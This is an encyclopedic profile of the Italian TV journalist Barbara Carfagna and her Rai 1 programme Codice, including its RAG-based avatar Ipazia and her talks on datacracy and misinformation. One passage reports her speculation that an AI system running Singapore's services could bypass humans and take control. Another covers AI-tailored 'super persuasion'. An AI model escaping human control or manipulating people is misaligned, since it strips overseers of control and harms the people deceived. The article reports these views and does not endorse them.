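# Barbara Carfagna, RAI journalist and presenter of Codice

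## TG1 reporter and presenter, and the move to technology (until 2017)

Barbara Carfagna is an Italian television journalist who specialises in digital technology. She presents bulletins on TG1, the news programme of Rai 1, the main channel of Italy's public broadcaster, RAI. Since 2017 she has also written and presented *Codice – La vita è digitale* ("Code: life is digital"), a late-night Rai 1 programme on subjects such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing and bitcoin. Searches for her name also bring up Mara Carfagna, a politician and a different person.

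Her work matters to how Italians hear about AI mainly because it is on television. Specialist magazines and podcasts reach people who are already interested, but television reaches nearly everyone. In 2024, 94.1% of Italians watched it, according to a report by the research institute Censis that Prima Pagina News covered. RAI and Mediaset, its big commercial rival, were among the report's sponsors, and Censis counted viewers of every kind of television, including the 58.4% who watch over the internet. The figure also doesn't measure how many people stay up to watch *Codice*. Still, a presenter whom viewers know from the news may reach people who would never look for a programme about algorithms. In September 2026 Carfagna added an AI avatar, Ipazia, to the programme. It can answer in real time and put questions to guests, according to Adnkronos' *Chi è e cosa può fare Ipazia, l'avatar che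 con l'AI sbarca* (2026), a news agency report.

### RAI and TG1

RAI belongs to the Italian state, and politics has shaped its newsrooms. A reform in the mid-1970s transferred control of the company from the government to parliament. The two main channels became competitors, each with its own news programme and political leaning. TG1 first went out under that name in March 1976 with a Catholic director, Emilio Rossi, while a socialist, Andrea Barbato, ran its rival, TG2. RAI had already been broadcasting the bulletin daily since January 1954, and it is the longest-running programme on Italian television.

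In January 2019, TG1's director, Giuseppe Carboni, told a parliamentary committee that websites, social networks, apps and all-news channels had given people more places to get information over the previous ten years, according to the Italian Senate's transcript. Carfagna turned to digital subjects during roughly the same years, so she was reporting on a change that her own newsroom was going through.

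A TG1 bulletin lasts about 35 minutes, and usually a single newsreader presents it and introduces short reports. This format suits events better than ideas. The newsroom runs longer pieces on two other programmes, Speciale TG1 and TV7, a magazine that dates from January 1963. A TG1 journalist who wants to explain something unfamiliar, and to let the people in the story talk for more than a few seconds, has to use one of these programmes.

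### Education and reporting

Few of the facts about Carfagna's early career come with a date. Most of her biographies are short profiles by schools and conferences that engage her, and organisers often write these from text that the speaker sends them. Two of her profiles have such similar wording that this seems to have happened here. Bologna Business School's faculty profile, *Barbara Carfagna*, opens with "Journalist, university lecturer, author, Rai presenter". Festival Economia's *Barbara Carfagna*, a speaker's page for a 2026 economics festival, has almost the same opening, with "broadcaster" in place of "presenter". When such profiles agree on a fact, they probably both took it from the same source.

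The only source for her education is the business school BBS, which lists a degree in literature and philosophy without naming the university, the year or the subject of her thesis. *Lettere e Filosofia* was long the name of a whole faculty at Italian universities that included historians and linguists as well as philosophers, so the phrase doesn't show how much philosophy she studied. BBS's newer profile, also titled *Barbara Carfagna*, omits both the degree and her earlier reporting, and presents her as a specialist in innovation and digital culture.

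None of these profiles gives the year she became a journalist or the year she joined RAI. The earliest work she has dated is a 2001 report from Cambodia, which she mentioned in an interview with the school, BBS's *Dialogs. Barbara Carfagna* (2018). She did not say who commissioned it, so it does not show that she was already at RAI. She also mistakenly placed the trip thirty years after Pol Pot's regime. The Khmer Rouge took power in 1975 and fell in 1979, a little over twenty years before her trip.

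For TG1 she worked on what BBS calls "major Italian news investigations and mysteries". The phrase probably translates *cronaca*, the coverage of crime, courts and disasters, and *misteri*, the word Italian journalists use for killings, bombings and disappearances that the courts never fully explained. The school's profile names no cases and gives no years, so it doesn't show which investigations she followed or whether she broke any news on them.

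Carfagna may not have given up crime reporting when she moved into technology. The school's profile mentions a talk she gave in 2018, so the school must have written it that year or later, yet it describes her investigations in the present tense, alongside her work on science, philosophy and the digital economy for TV7 and Speciale TG1. Either the school was using an old text or she was doing both kinds of work at once.

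Her role as a presenter has firmer support, because one of the sources, the news site Blitz Quotidiano, was not promoting an event she was taking part in. It described her as a TG1 presenter when it announced *Codice*, so she was already reading the news before she had her own programme. She kept presenting after *Codice* began, when the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, listed her as a panel moderator and TG1 anchorwoman. In 2026 Festival Economia still described her as presenting the bulletins, as well as making international reports for TV7 and Speciale TG1. None of the three sources specifies when she first presented a bulletin or which of the day's editions she has presented.

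### First reports on digital life

*L'io digitale* ("The digital self"), which aired on Speciale TG1, is the clearest sign that Carfagna was making long reports on technology before *Codice*. One sign of how specialists received it is a short message, *Speciale Tg1*, on the mailing list of the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Politecnico di Torino. In it, Diego Latella, a computer scientist at an institute of Italy's National Research Council in Pisa, suggested that the list's members watch the report.

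Latella recommended the programme to his colleagues, with a reservation. He wrote that, apart from a few "Pindaric flights" towards the end, it also dealt with very specific and current problems. A *volo pindarico*, named after the Greek poet Pindar, is a leap from one idea to another without the steps in between, and Italians use the phrase of a speaker who gets carried away and loses the thread. Latella did not say which passages he meant, and he did not accuse Carfagna of getting anything wrong.

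Nobody on the list replied, and one friendly message is weak evidence of how she was received. It is still better evidence in some respects than the organisers' profiles, because Latella was not introducing her to an audience and had the training to notice a bad explanation.

Latella did not give the broadcast date, list Carfagna's interviewees or say which problems he found so specific. His link led to Rai.tv, the video site that RAI replaced with its streaming service RaiPlay in September 2016, so the report probably aired before then, at least some months before *Codice*. Its three-word title suggests an interest in what becomes of a person's identity once so much of it exists as data, but that is only a guess.

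Another TG1 report, *Onlife*, dealt with daily life in Singapore. The philosopher Luciano Floridi coined the title word for a life in which online and offline are no longer separate. Carfagna made the report some time before November 2018, when an interviewer for BBS asked her about it, so it may have come before or after the first episodes of *Codice*. The interviewer recalled a city-state where data regulate services, security and even relationships, and where people seemed fairly content to give up some freedom in return for welfare and safety, and asked whether certain past regimes had not promised the same.

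Carfagna answered by returning to Cambodia. She argued that Singapore was new in steering people's behaviour without violence, through a close study of data and human nature. She sometimes thought Pol Pot would have used such a system in place of violent repression if he had had one. But she also saw Singapore as a very efficient society, produced by an emergency with technical help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The country has few natural resources, a difficult environment and several ethnic groups living close together. She called it almost an open-air experiment for MIT and Silicon Valley.

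The comparison is striking but overstated. Singapore canes some offenders and hangs others, so its data systems work alongside force and have not replaced it. Some of her examples are also less new than they sound. In a talk on the day of the interview, which BBS wrote up as *Barbara Carfagna explains Datacracy* (2018), she described sensors that check whether ageing taxi drivers are still fit to drive. Those who are not are offered another job or retirement. She also described gates that charge cars a steep toll on roads the authorities want to keep clear. The first example does involve the automated assessment of a person. The second is road pricing, which Singapore has run electronically since 1998 and which needs no artificial intelligence. Her larger worry still holds, since a government can guide people very effectively with small, dull systems. But a viewer who wants to know what AI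 in particular has changed needs the two kinds of system to be distinguished.

She also found things while reporting that didn't fit the gloomier theories. She told BBS about a nursing home she had visited in Japan, where robots and human carers looked after the residents together. The residents preferred to exercise with the robots because they felt less awkward about their disabilities in front of a machine that could not judge them. The anecdote is undated and proves nothing about care homes in general, but someone reasoning about robots without seeing them in use would probably have missed this preference.

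### Her reasons for the subject

In her public remarks of 2018, Carfagna explained why she thought technology needed a journalist, but did not describe a moment when she decided to change beats. BBS reported that she considered the revolution under way to be above all philosophical, because it had changed how people experience time and space, so that a person's presence no longer depends on where their body is. She told the audience that some people are aware of what data do, while others have no idea that anything is happening.

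Carfagna said that good journalism should "make people aware of the consequences of the transfer of data", and that only awareness could give society the right direction. In the interview, she said she was frightened by the use of technology in politics and in systems of discipline because she saw a possibility of "hacking" free will. She described the human mind as an extraordinary mechanism but, for now, an easily tamed one. Explaining the technology to the public, she said, would limit the chance of people being regulated without knowing it.

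However, someone who understands what a phone company or a ministry does with data may still have no practical way to refuse. Carfagna seems to have seen this problem, because in the same interview she argued that safety and democracy in the digital world would need a political structure above the nations, modelled on the supranational bodies for defence and human rights. On this view, public understanding was one part of the remedy, and the part a television journalist could contribute to.

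She gave these reasons in late 2018, and hindsight may have made them neater than they were. They fit the rest of what is known: the philosophy in her degree, the title of *L'io digitale*, and the word she borrowed from Floridi for the Singapore report. Her years of crime reporting influenced them less. She did not connect surveillance with the Italian investigations she had covered in either the talk or the interview, and the old assignment she recalled was the one in Cambodia. By then she had been acting on these reasons for more than a year on her own programme, *Codice*, which Rai 1 had given six late-evening episodes from 28 July 2017.

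## Codice on Rai 1, 2017 to 2026

RAI seems to have begun *Codice* as a summer trial. Blitz Quotidiano announced six episodes in which Carfagna would explain both the opportunities and the problems of digital technology. The subjects included bitcoin, artificial intelligence and *città telematiche*, or networked cities. Citing specialist television sites, Blitz Quotidiano also reported that RAI would add the programme to its winter schedule if the ratings were good.

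The episodes aired on consecutive Fridays, according to epguides.tv's listing for *Codice*. The first was *Denaro "liquido"?* ("'Liquid' money?"), and the next two dealt with robots and with whether work is really "human". Carfagna was talking about AI on Rai 1 more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

It is unclear whether the winter run ever happened. Every date in the listing, which covers 2017 to 2022, falls between 1 July and 2 September. But the 2020 entries start at episode seven, so the listing may be missing six earlier episodes, which RAI could have shown at another time of year. Otherwise, *Codice* looks like a summer programme. Italian channels keep their most expensive shows for autumn and spring, when advertisers pay more, which leaves room in August for programmes such as *Codice*.

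### Format and subjects

Festival Economia credits Carfagna as the creator and host of *Codice*, so she presumably has a large say in which questions are covered on the programme. A TG1 newsreader usually does not have that say over a bulletin. Each episode covers one theme through interviews and filmed reports.

Many of the themes are philosophical, like those of her earlier reports such as *L'io digitale*. Of the 28 titles that epguides.tv lists, 11 end in a question mark. *I robot: umani, troppo umani?* ("Robots: human, all too human?") borrows from Nietzsche, and *Uno, Nessuno... Digitale?* from Pirandello's novel about a man who discovers that everyone he knows sees a different version of him. The titles became plainer after 2020. Carfagna presented an episode called *Criptovalute* ("Cryptocurrencies") in 2021 and one called *Il Metaverso* in 2022, eight months after Facebook renamed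 itself Meta.

None of the 28 titles mentions AI regulation or the danger of people losing control of AI. *Arbitrio umano, decisioni digitali?* ("Human will, digital decisions?"), from August 2019, comes closest. The year before, Carfagna had said she feared that technology could "hack" free will. The programme covered the risk of deception more often, with *La società dei fake* ("The society of fakes") in 2018 and *Falso: la nuova realtà?* ("False: the new reality?") in 2022.

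An episode's title can also leave out part of its content. The listing calls the episode of 22 July 2022 *La società dei dati* ("The data society"), but it also covered military cyber defence. dicorinto.it's *Difesa digitale* (2022) names the guest as General Scalese, who led the *Comando Operazioni in Rete*, the Italian armed forces' command for operations on computer networks. The head of a command knows what it does but is unlikely to volunteer its failures on television, so an interview of this kind depends heavily on the interviewer's questions.

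### "Alieni" and the generation gap

Carfagna invited another office-holder for "Alieni" ("Aliens"), an episode about people in their twenties and their parents that Rai 1 scheduled for 23:30 on 6 September 2024. According to Prima Pagina News' *Rai1* (2024), the episode's premise was that today's twenty-year-olds are the first not to know the world before the internet. They grew up conducting their relationships through social networks. This has widened the ordinary gap between parents and children until each often seems alien to the other.

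To support this, the announcement said that young people rank work only eighth among their values, have little sex and lack professional ambition by the standards of their elders. It added that they make time for private life and put the environment ahead of their own well-being. According to the agency, labour consultants believed that this change, together with the falling birth rate, was starting to reduce companies' productivity.

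The guests were Maria Teresa Bellucci, the deputy labour minister and a psychologist; Gabriele Sani, head of psychiatry at the Gemelli hospital in Rome; the venture capitalist Massimiliano Magrini; a professor, Ornella Corazza; and an economic consultant named De Fusco. Prima Pagina News published its notice before the broadcast, so the argument in it is the programme's, and any of the five may have disputed it on air. The announced list is also lopsided, with officials and professionals but nobody who was there to speak as a twenty-year-old.

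The premise is plausible but hard to establish. Italians in their twenties in 2024 had grown up with smartphones, but they had also been through a pandemic in their teens or early twenties and faced low starting pay and expensive housing. Any of these could make someone less ambitious at work. Some of the differences may also disappear as people get older. To isolate the effect of the internet, a researcher would need to compare these young people with earlier generations at the same age, or with people their own age who had spent much less time online. The announcement cites no such comparison, and no survey for the claim that work comes eighth.

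It also contains a mistake. The episode was to feature a story from England, where, according to the agency, months of street protests had forced the government to ban hormonal and surgical gender transition for minors. The British government's emergency order of May 2024 was narrower. It stopped private clinics from starting under-18s on puberty blockers, the drugs that delay puberty. It did not cover the hormones that some older teenagers take to transition, and the health service already reserved surgery for adults. The agency or the programme's press office may have introduced the error, and Carfagna may have described the order correctly on air.

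### Casilli on AI and labour

A year later *Codice* interviewed Antonio Casilli, an Italian sociologist who teaches in Paris and criticises the AI industry. He announced the interview in casilli.fr's *I Was Interviewed by Italian National Broadcast for Their Program "Codice"* (2025), dated 22 August, and wrote that the programme's report revealed "the essential truth" about AI.

Casilli is best known for arguing that automation depends on a large amount of human work that its users don't see. In his book *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for Robots", 2019), he described people who label images, transcribe recordings and check the output of software, often for a few cents a task and often in poor countries. A model learns to recognise a pedestrian partly because people have drawn boxes around thousands of pedestrians. Casilli argues that the fear that robots will abolish work distracts from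 how companies already break work into small pieces and pay badly for them.

Casilli's argument about hidden labour corrects the common picture of AI as something that runs by itself, and it addresses the question about "human" work that *Codice* had raised in its third episode. It does not show that AI will not replace other workers, since a system that needed thousands of labellers to build may still replace far more people once it works. Casilli's praise for the report is worth less as a review because he appeared in it, but it suggests that he did not think the editors had distorted his views.

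### Digital sovereignty

The episode of 7 August 2026 was about whether Europe can be sovereign without controlling its technologies, a question that Adnkronos' *Barbara Carfagna presenta 'Codice' su Rai1* (2026) attributed to Carfagna. It covered topics from the hybrid threat on NATO's eastern flank to the pursuit of digital autonomy. A hybrid threat is a hostile campaign that stops short of open war, using means such as cyberattacks, sabotage, satellite navigation jamming and disinformation.

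The two subjects are connected because digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of Europe, to control the technologies it depends on. A ministry that keeps its files on a foreign company's servers can lose access to them if the company fails or its home government orders it to cut off the service. This is mostly a commercial risk in peacetime, but it becomes a matter of defence for a country that faces sabotage and cyberattacks.

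Carfagna's wording suggests the answer "no", but the answer depends largely on what "controlling" means. If it means making everything at home, no country is sovereign, because the most advanced chips need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and American design software. Under a more modest definition, a state only has to be able to change supplier before the loss of one does serious harm.

People working on AI for RAI have made a similar argument about the broadcaster's own systems. Rascio (2024), in slides published by the industry group HD Forum Italia, recommended that RAI avoid tying its services to any one technology provider, so that it could switch quickly to an equivalent service when necessary. He also advised RAI to watch open-source tools and balance them with commercial products, partly to control costs. This idea of sovereignty is less dramatic than the one in Carfagna's question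 and much easier to put into practice.

### Audience and survival

The August 2026 episode followed the midnight news. Earlier episodes of *Codice* had also started late, at 23:45 in July 2022 and at 23:30 for "Alieni", so people who had to get up for work were unlikely to see the end live. They can also watch the programme on RaiPlay at a more convenient time. Neither Blitz Quotidiano nor Prima Pagina News gave an audience figure in its announcement, and the programme's reach remains uncertain.

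The better evidence of Codice's success is that RAI kept renewing it. The 2026 edition was the tenth, according to *Codice presenta Ipazia l'intelligenza artificiale che dialoga con gli ospiti* (2026), a page on the aggregator Zazoom that reproduces the opening of an article by the news site Lettera43. That fits a new edition every summer since 2017. Nine renewals are weaker evidence of success in a late-night summer slot than in prime time, because a public broadcaster may be happy to give a late-night summer slot to a serious programme with a small audience.

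### Ipazia

On 4 September 2026, several Italian outlets reported that *Codice* was introducing an AI avatar. Its name, Ipazia, is the Italian form of Hypatia, the mathematician and philosopher of ancient Alexandria. Spot and Web's *Rai sperimenta l'intelligenza artificiale in tv* (2026) described the avatar as moving AI on television from a subject that programmes cover to an active presence in them.

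Lettera43 described a system that people can question freely and that reacts to them, composing its answers during the conversation. Exchanges with the AI become part of the programme. These claims, like the one that it can question guests, describe what Ipazia could do. The stories appeared in the morning and afternoon, hours before the programme's usual slot, and do not report how it performed on air, including which guests it questioned, what it asked and whether its answers were any good.

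Carfagna discussed the project with the marketing and media magazine Engage. Engage's *L'AI entra in televisione* (2026) describes it as a test built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and ten years of content, which could lead to new uses for archives and for AI on television. *Codice* alone would account for a little over nine years of content, with ten editions from July 2017 to September 2026. The ten-year figure may count editions as years, or the archive may include older reports.

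### How retrieval-augmented generation works

A language model is trained on a huge quantity of text and generates an answer one piece at a time, without necessarily retrieving any source. Aprano, in *Le nuova frontiere dell'AI*, an explainer for the publisher Rizzoli Education, pointed out that a model is not a real-time encyclopaedia. Its training text may not cover an interview that Rai 1 showed at midnight in 2019, and if someone asks about that interview, the model may generate a plausible but invented one. RAG reduces this problem by retrieving relevant text and supplying it to the model before it generates an answer.

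Before anyone asks a question, software turns the archive into text, which for television means transcribing the speech, and cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A second program, an embedding model, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists even if they share few words. The system stores these lists as an index.

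When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a list of numbers too. The system then scores each passage by how closely its list points in the same direction as the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p* it is

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

where *q* · *p* means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |*q*| and |*p*| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the two have little to do with each other. The system picks the passages with the highest scores and hands them to the language model along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

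Here is an illustration with invented passages and lists of only two numbers, where a real system would use hundreds or thousands. A viewer asks, "Can a machine hold a conversation?", and the question becomes (4, 3). The archive has three passages:

| Invented passage | Its numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: an engineer says machines lose the thread after a few exchanges | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| 2025: a linguist describes talking to a chatbot for an hour | (5, 12) | 0.86 |
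| 2021: an economist explains bitcoin | (−3, 4) | 0 |

The first score is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 24/25. If the system retrieves only the best match, the model is given the engineer's remark, and its answer will be that machines can't hold a conversation for long, which matches the archive but is badly out of date.

This matters especially for *Codice*, because an archive of interviews about technology becomes outdated faster than one about Roman history. Cosine similarity measures how close passages are in meaning, regardless of when somebody was speaking. Developers can deal with this by storing a date with every passage, favouring recent passages or telling the model to give the year of any statement it uses. In the example, even retrieving two passages instead of one would help if the model could see their dates.

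Cutting the text into passages causes other errors. If one passage contains a guest's claim and the next contains Carfagna's objection, the system may retrieve the claim alone. It may also lose track of who was speaking and present a question she asked for the sake of argument as her own opinion. Transcription software gets names wrong, and a language model can add details from its training that aren't in any of the passages, even if it is instructed not to.

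The archive can also contain errors. If the mistaken account of the British order on puberty blockers aired in "Alieni", a RAG system could repeat it even when working correctly, and the answer would carry RAI's name with no guest there to object. Because an archive of interviews is largely a collection of opinions, a good answer from it has to include who made each claim and in what year.

Lettera43 reported that Ipazia began as a company RAG, the kind that firms use to search their own documents, and called the technology far more complex than a simple chatbot. That contrast is misleading, because many chatbots use RAG, which was a standard technique by 2026. Ipazia's studio setting would be more unusual. To talk with a guest there, an avatar also needs speech recognition, a synthetic voice and an animated face, all fast enough that the guest isn't left waiting. It would also have to ask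 good questions, whereas retrieval finds answers. The archive could help with this too. For example, if a guest had told *Codice* in 2018 that driverless taxis were three years away, Ipazia could read the prediction back to them.

### What RAI disclosed, and the plan for RaiPlay

The opening of Lettera43's article and the summaries above the Adnkronos, Engage and Spot and Web stories don't name the language model behind Ipazia or the company that supplied it, or mention any test of its accuracy. RAI may have given these details elsewhere. The supplier's identity is an obvious question a month after the episode on sovereignty. RAG makes it easier to change suppliers because the archive stays separate from the language model. Replacing the embedding model takes more work because the system must convert every passage again.

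A test of Ipazia's accuracy would not be difficult to design. RAI's staff could write a few hundred questions, including some the archive cannot answer and some whose answers have changed since 2017. They could then count how often Ipazia answered correctly, presented an old statement as current, or reported that it had found nothing.

A test would matter more if RaiPlay users could question the archive of interviews and reports themselves, which Adnkronos described as a prospect. On *Codice*, Carfagna can correct the avatar on the spot, and an editor can remove a bad answer if RAI records the exchange in advance. RaiPlay users would have neither protection. Linking each answer to the relevant moment in the original video would help considerably, because users could check who said what, and when.

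If it works, the RaiPlay version could be more valuable than the avatar, because few people will watch nine years of late-night television to find the one interview that answers their question about digital health. Rascio had already listed classifying images and archive material among the uses of AI relevant to RAI, and searchable interviews would extend that work to the public.

Il Fatto Quotidiano was warier in *L'intelligenza artificiale invade la tv* (2026), published three days after the Ipazia stories. It grouped the avatar with a humanoid robot on *Forum*, Mediaset's courtroom show, and AI-generated promotional clips for *Ballando con le Stelle*, Rai 1's celebrity dance contest. The newspaper described AI as "invading" television and asked how this affects viewers. The answer probably differs between the three. The robot is a novelty, and the clips mainly affect the people who used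 to make them. Ipazia provides information to people who watch the programme to understand technology, and a viewer who hears it answer fluently next to a journalist from the evening news may well assume that somebody has checked what it says.

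## Radio, teaching, writing and public speaking (2018 to 2026)

On 25 November 2017, four months after the first episode of *Codice*, Carfagna gave a TEDx talk in Trento titled "Hyperhistory – the disappearance of linear time". Provincia autonoma di Trento's *F.A.R.E* (2017), a press release the provincial government published that day, includes a short extract from the talk. The older of BBS's two profiles of her dates the talk to 2018, perhaps because the video went online then.

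### Hyperhistory

Luciano Floridi coined the term "hyperhistory". He classifies societies by how far they rely on technologies for recording and processing information, including writing. Prehistoric societies had none of these technologies. People in history lived better with them but could manage without. A medieval town that lost its records in a fire, for example, would still bring in the harvest. A hyperhistorical society cannot function without them. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi suggested testing for this by asking whether a cyberattack could seriously threaten the society. The three terms describe ways of living more than periods, so all three can exist in the same century.

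Carfagna told the audience that people already live in hyperhistory and that every day they produce eight times as much data as all the information in America's libraries. She said the present has expanded and risks becoming an "eternal present" of constant action, in which *ozio*, or idleness, disappears. She thought this a serious loss because the great thinkers who built our society meditated in idle hours. She added that some people were trying to give the internet a sense of time with new technologies. She may have meant blockchain, which keeps records in a fixed order, but this isn't clear from the extract.

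Floridi's book contains both the word and the comparison with American libraries. He had also warned of a perpetual present, but he was worried about memory, because people overwrite digital documents and the old versions vanish. Carfagna was worried that people were too busy to think. The defence of idleness therefore looks like her own addition to Floridi, although the idea is ancient. Aristotle thought that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure.

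Recommending idleness was a bold choice, because the theme that year was *fare*, "to do", and the 700 people in the audience had come to hear about action. But the library figure doesn't support her conclusion very well. Most of the world's data consists of things like video and machine logs that nobody will ever look at, so its growth doesn't show that anyone has less time to think. Figures on how people spend their day would have been better evidence. The leisured thinkers of antiquity had slaves to do the work, and machines could free people's time more decently if the people who own the machines allow it.

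### "Datacracy" in Bologna

On 15 November 2018 Carfagna opened the autumn series of Innovation Talks at Bologna Business School with "Datacracy", a talk on the future of democracy. Her interview with the school that day, which covered Singapore, free will and much else, is the fullest statement of her views outside *Codice*.

She described a "Society of Oracles", in which people now consult algorithms as the Greeks consulted the oracle at Delphi. The algorithms identify what is stressing people and steer them towards healthier habits. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, would learn when a household gets up and what it cooks, and then guide its shopping. She didn't expect this to make everyone the same, as long as people understood the mechanisms around them.

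She objected to algorithms mainly because they "crystallise" the past. A system that works from people's earlier behaviour tends to give them more of the same. She liked this on Twitter, which analysed her data and gave her a kind of personal press review. But she thought it had led to disasters in politics, because sorting people into groups that already agree strengthens their prejudices and encourages others to invent stories that fit them.

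She described a real problem well, but her remedy was confused. She expected AI to escape the past once people developed it properly, because it would then rest on constant learning instead of an algorithm. Learning systems also run on algorithms, and they learn mostly from past behaviour. A recommendation system that updates after every click can reinforce a habit faster than one that never learns.

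On state power, she predicted that Singapore's methods would soon spread to every country through large digital companies. The English text has "digital societies", probably a mistranslation of *società*, which also means "companies". She argued that people were building the digital world around commerce and efficiency, without what Floridi calls a human project at its centre. She wanted supranational bodies to correct this because she thought no single government could be trusted to do so. She recognised that this would be difficult, since nationalism was growing stronger while digital borders fell, and dictatorships were becoming more efficient. Her proposal doesn't really overcome these obstacles, because a supranational body needs the consent of governments, and the governments she feared most would either stay out or want a vote.

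She called China's "social rating" very invasive and said that people born into it would no longer notice or question it. In 2018 China had local pilot schemes and blacklists, including one of people who had defied court orders to pay their debts, but no single national score for each citizen. A blacklist can still keep someone off a plane, though, and her point about people growing used to such a system applies even without a national score.

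Carfagna also asked whether the computer system that runs Singapore's services might one day manage itself and become the real leader, bypassing humans. She wouldn't rule it out, but she didn't explain how it might happen. This is her clearest known statement on AI escaping human control.

She was much more cheerful about the Italian economy. She expected craft goods to become luxuries, digital tools to help artisans produce them, and factories to gain from robots. She told people in their twenties to think about what they could create instead of what was disappearing. She also hoped that blockchain would protect Italian products from counterfeiters. Blockchain makes a record of a handbag's origin very hard to alter, but a counterfeiter can still attach a genuine record to a fake handbag, so someone has to check the bag itself.

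### Teaching and institutional roles

Carfagna's profiles list different roles, and only the profile for the 2026 Trento festival is dated. The older Bologna profile is from 2018 or later.

| Role | BBS, older profile | BBS, newer profile | Festival Economia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches Digital Society at La Sapienza, Rome | Yes | No | "University lecturer" only |
| Bologna Business School | Adjunct faculty | Core faculty | No |
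| Honorary member, Aspen Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scientific committee, Eurispes' International Observatory | Yes | No | No |
| Board, Centro Studi sul Federalismo | No | Yes | No |
| *Il Sole 24 Ore* | Contributor | No | Columnist |
| *La Stampa* | Contributor | No | No |

A missing role doesn't prove that she gave it up, because short profiles leave things out. The La Sapienza post seems to suit her best, since the older profile places it in sociology and she covers how technology affects people. Her Bologna page lists Artificial Intelligence for Business and describes "Leaders Corners", sessions in which senior executives discuss real decisions with participants. This format suits her because she interviews people for a living, but it also means that students hear about AI largely from people who run companies.

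Eurispes is a private Italian research institute best known for its yearly report on the state of the country. The Aspen Institute hosts discussions among politicians, executives and academics, many of them closed to the public. The Centro Studi sul Federalismo, a think tank supported by the Compagnia di San Paolo foundation, studies federalism and European integration. Carfagna addressed a closely related subject in 2018, when she argued for political structures above the national level.

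The older profile also describes her speaking for companies, and both mention work for Ambrosetti, which runs a yearly gathering of business and political leaders on Lake Como. Many Italian journalists do this kind of work, and it gives them access to people who rarely talk to reporters. But a presenter may later have to question a company that has hired her. None of the profiles shows that this has happened to Carfagna or separates her paid engagements from her unpaid ones.

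### *Infosfera* and the radio podcasts

Carfagna wrote and hosted *Infosfera*, a column on the digital world for Rai 1. It was a *rubrica*, a regular short item, so each instalment was presumably shorter than an episode of *Codice*. The title is another word that Floridi made popular, for the whole environment of information in which people live. Festival dell'Economia (2024) mentioned the column when it listed her as a speaker for that May. The festival's 2026 profile of her leaves it out, so the column may have ended by then.

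According to BBS, she has made two podcasts for Rai Radio 1 on AI, cybersecurity and society, *CodiceBeta* and *Pillole di EtaBeta*. BBS gives no dates, but Festival Economia still described her as hosting podcasts and programmes for the station in 2026. *Pillole* ("pills") is what Italian broadcasters call very short episodes, and *Eta Beta* is a Radio 1 programme on innovation that Massimo Cerofolini presents.

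### Newspapers and ChatGPT

Carfagna's profiles mention her work for *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Italy's main business newspaper, and the Turin daily *La Stampa*, but don't cite any particular article. They also call her an author without naming a book. This may only mean that she writes her own programmes, since *autrice* is the usual Italian word for that job. Her work for *Il Sole 24 Ore* helps explain why she spoke at the Trento Festival of Economics in 2024 and 2026, because the newspaper's publisher has helped organise the festival since 2022. Her speaker pages don't give the subjects of her sessions.

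Granelli opened *Su ChatGpt il confronto ideologico arriva prima dei benefici e delle criticità*, an undated magazine column from ChatGPT's early days, by quoting one of Carfagna's reflections on the chatbot. She wrote that Adriano Olivetti, the typewriter manufacturer, would probably see his dream fully realised only today. When he decided to develop a desktop computer in the early 1960s, he wanted every individual to be able to create what only a large company could design. She implied that ChatGPT has made this possible.

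The history is shaky. Adriano Olivetti died in February 1960, and his company launched its desktop machine, the Programma 101, in 1965, after his son Roberto had supported the small team that built it. The comparison is still useful. A person with a chatbot can draft a contract or write a small program that would once have required a firm, or at least a paid professional. But the owner of a Programma 101 had the machine on the desk, while ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and the company can change it, raise the price or withdraw it. Carfagna's 2026 question about digital sovereignty applies to individuals too.

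Granelli neither accepted nor rejected her comparison. He thought it was too early for sharp verdicts, which he believed would only split people into enthusiasts and reactionaries. He had already seen criminals use ChatGPT to fill convincing copies of real websites, and he expected many more. He also saw good uses, such as debating with it to learn a subject or testing alternatives to a plan, as long as a person always had the last word.

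### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High-Level Track* (2023) lists Carfagna as a panel moderator at that year's meeting but does not name her session. She moderated a panel about misinformation at the next forum, in Riyadh, on 15 December 2024. Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 1* (2024) has a transcript with her opening remarks, and the Internet Governance Forum's rough live captions, *High Level Session 1 Navigating the Misinformation Maze* (2024), include her conclusion.

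She had an hour for six speakers. Esam Alwagait came from the Saudi data and AI authority, Mohammed Ali Al-Qaed from Bahrain's government information authority, and Pearse O'Donohue from the European Commission. Natalia Gherman led the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism office, and Deemah Al-Yahya led the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Khaled Mansour was a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

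Carfagna opened by saying that attackers in the 1980s broke into computers to steal information, and later changed software to damage the physical systems it controlled. Now, she argued, they use cyberspace to influence public opinion, and generative AI has made this easy. She said that explaining that a story is fake no longer works, because bots and influencers can spread it to millions of people in ten seconds. She proposed using tools that analyse how a message spreads in real time instead.

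Such a tool might detect that 5,000 new accounts have posted the same link within a minute. Nobody has to decide whether the story is true, which is an advantage when people don't trust the government to decide. However, true stories can spread just as fast. Mansour described the images of freed prisoners that had come out of Syria a week earlier, along with a great many lies. Al-Qaed pointed to the opposite problem, misinformation that stays within small groups, where nobody deals with it and people become convinced it is true. A tool that detects sudden bursts would miss it.

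Carfagna, who was moderating, offered her own view when she told Alwagait that monitoring a message's behaviour might be the most effective way to stop it. She asked whether he had such a system. He replied that social networks use AI to flag alarming content and let users flag it too. He didn't really answer her question, since both methods mostly judge a message's content rather than its behaviour.

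She also warned of "super persuasion". Social media had allowed people to profile groups, she said, but generative AI could profile one person's tastes and weaknesses and produce false information just for them, like a precision weapon. Experiments on tailored persuasion have given mixed results. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) found that political messages from the model GPT-4 persuaded people, but that tailoring them to the reader made no measurable difference. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 argued more persuasively in live debates when it had its opponent's personal details.

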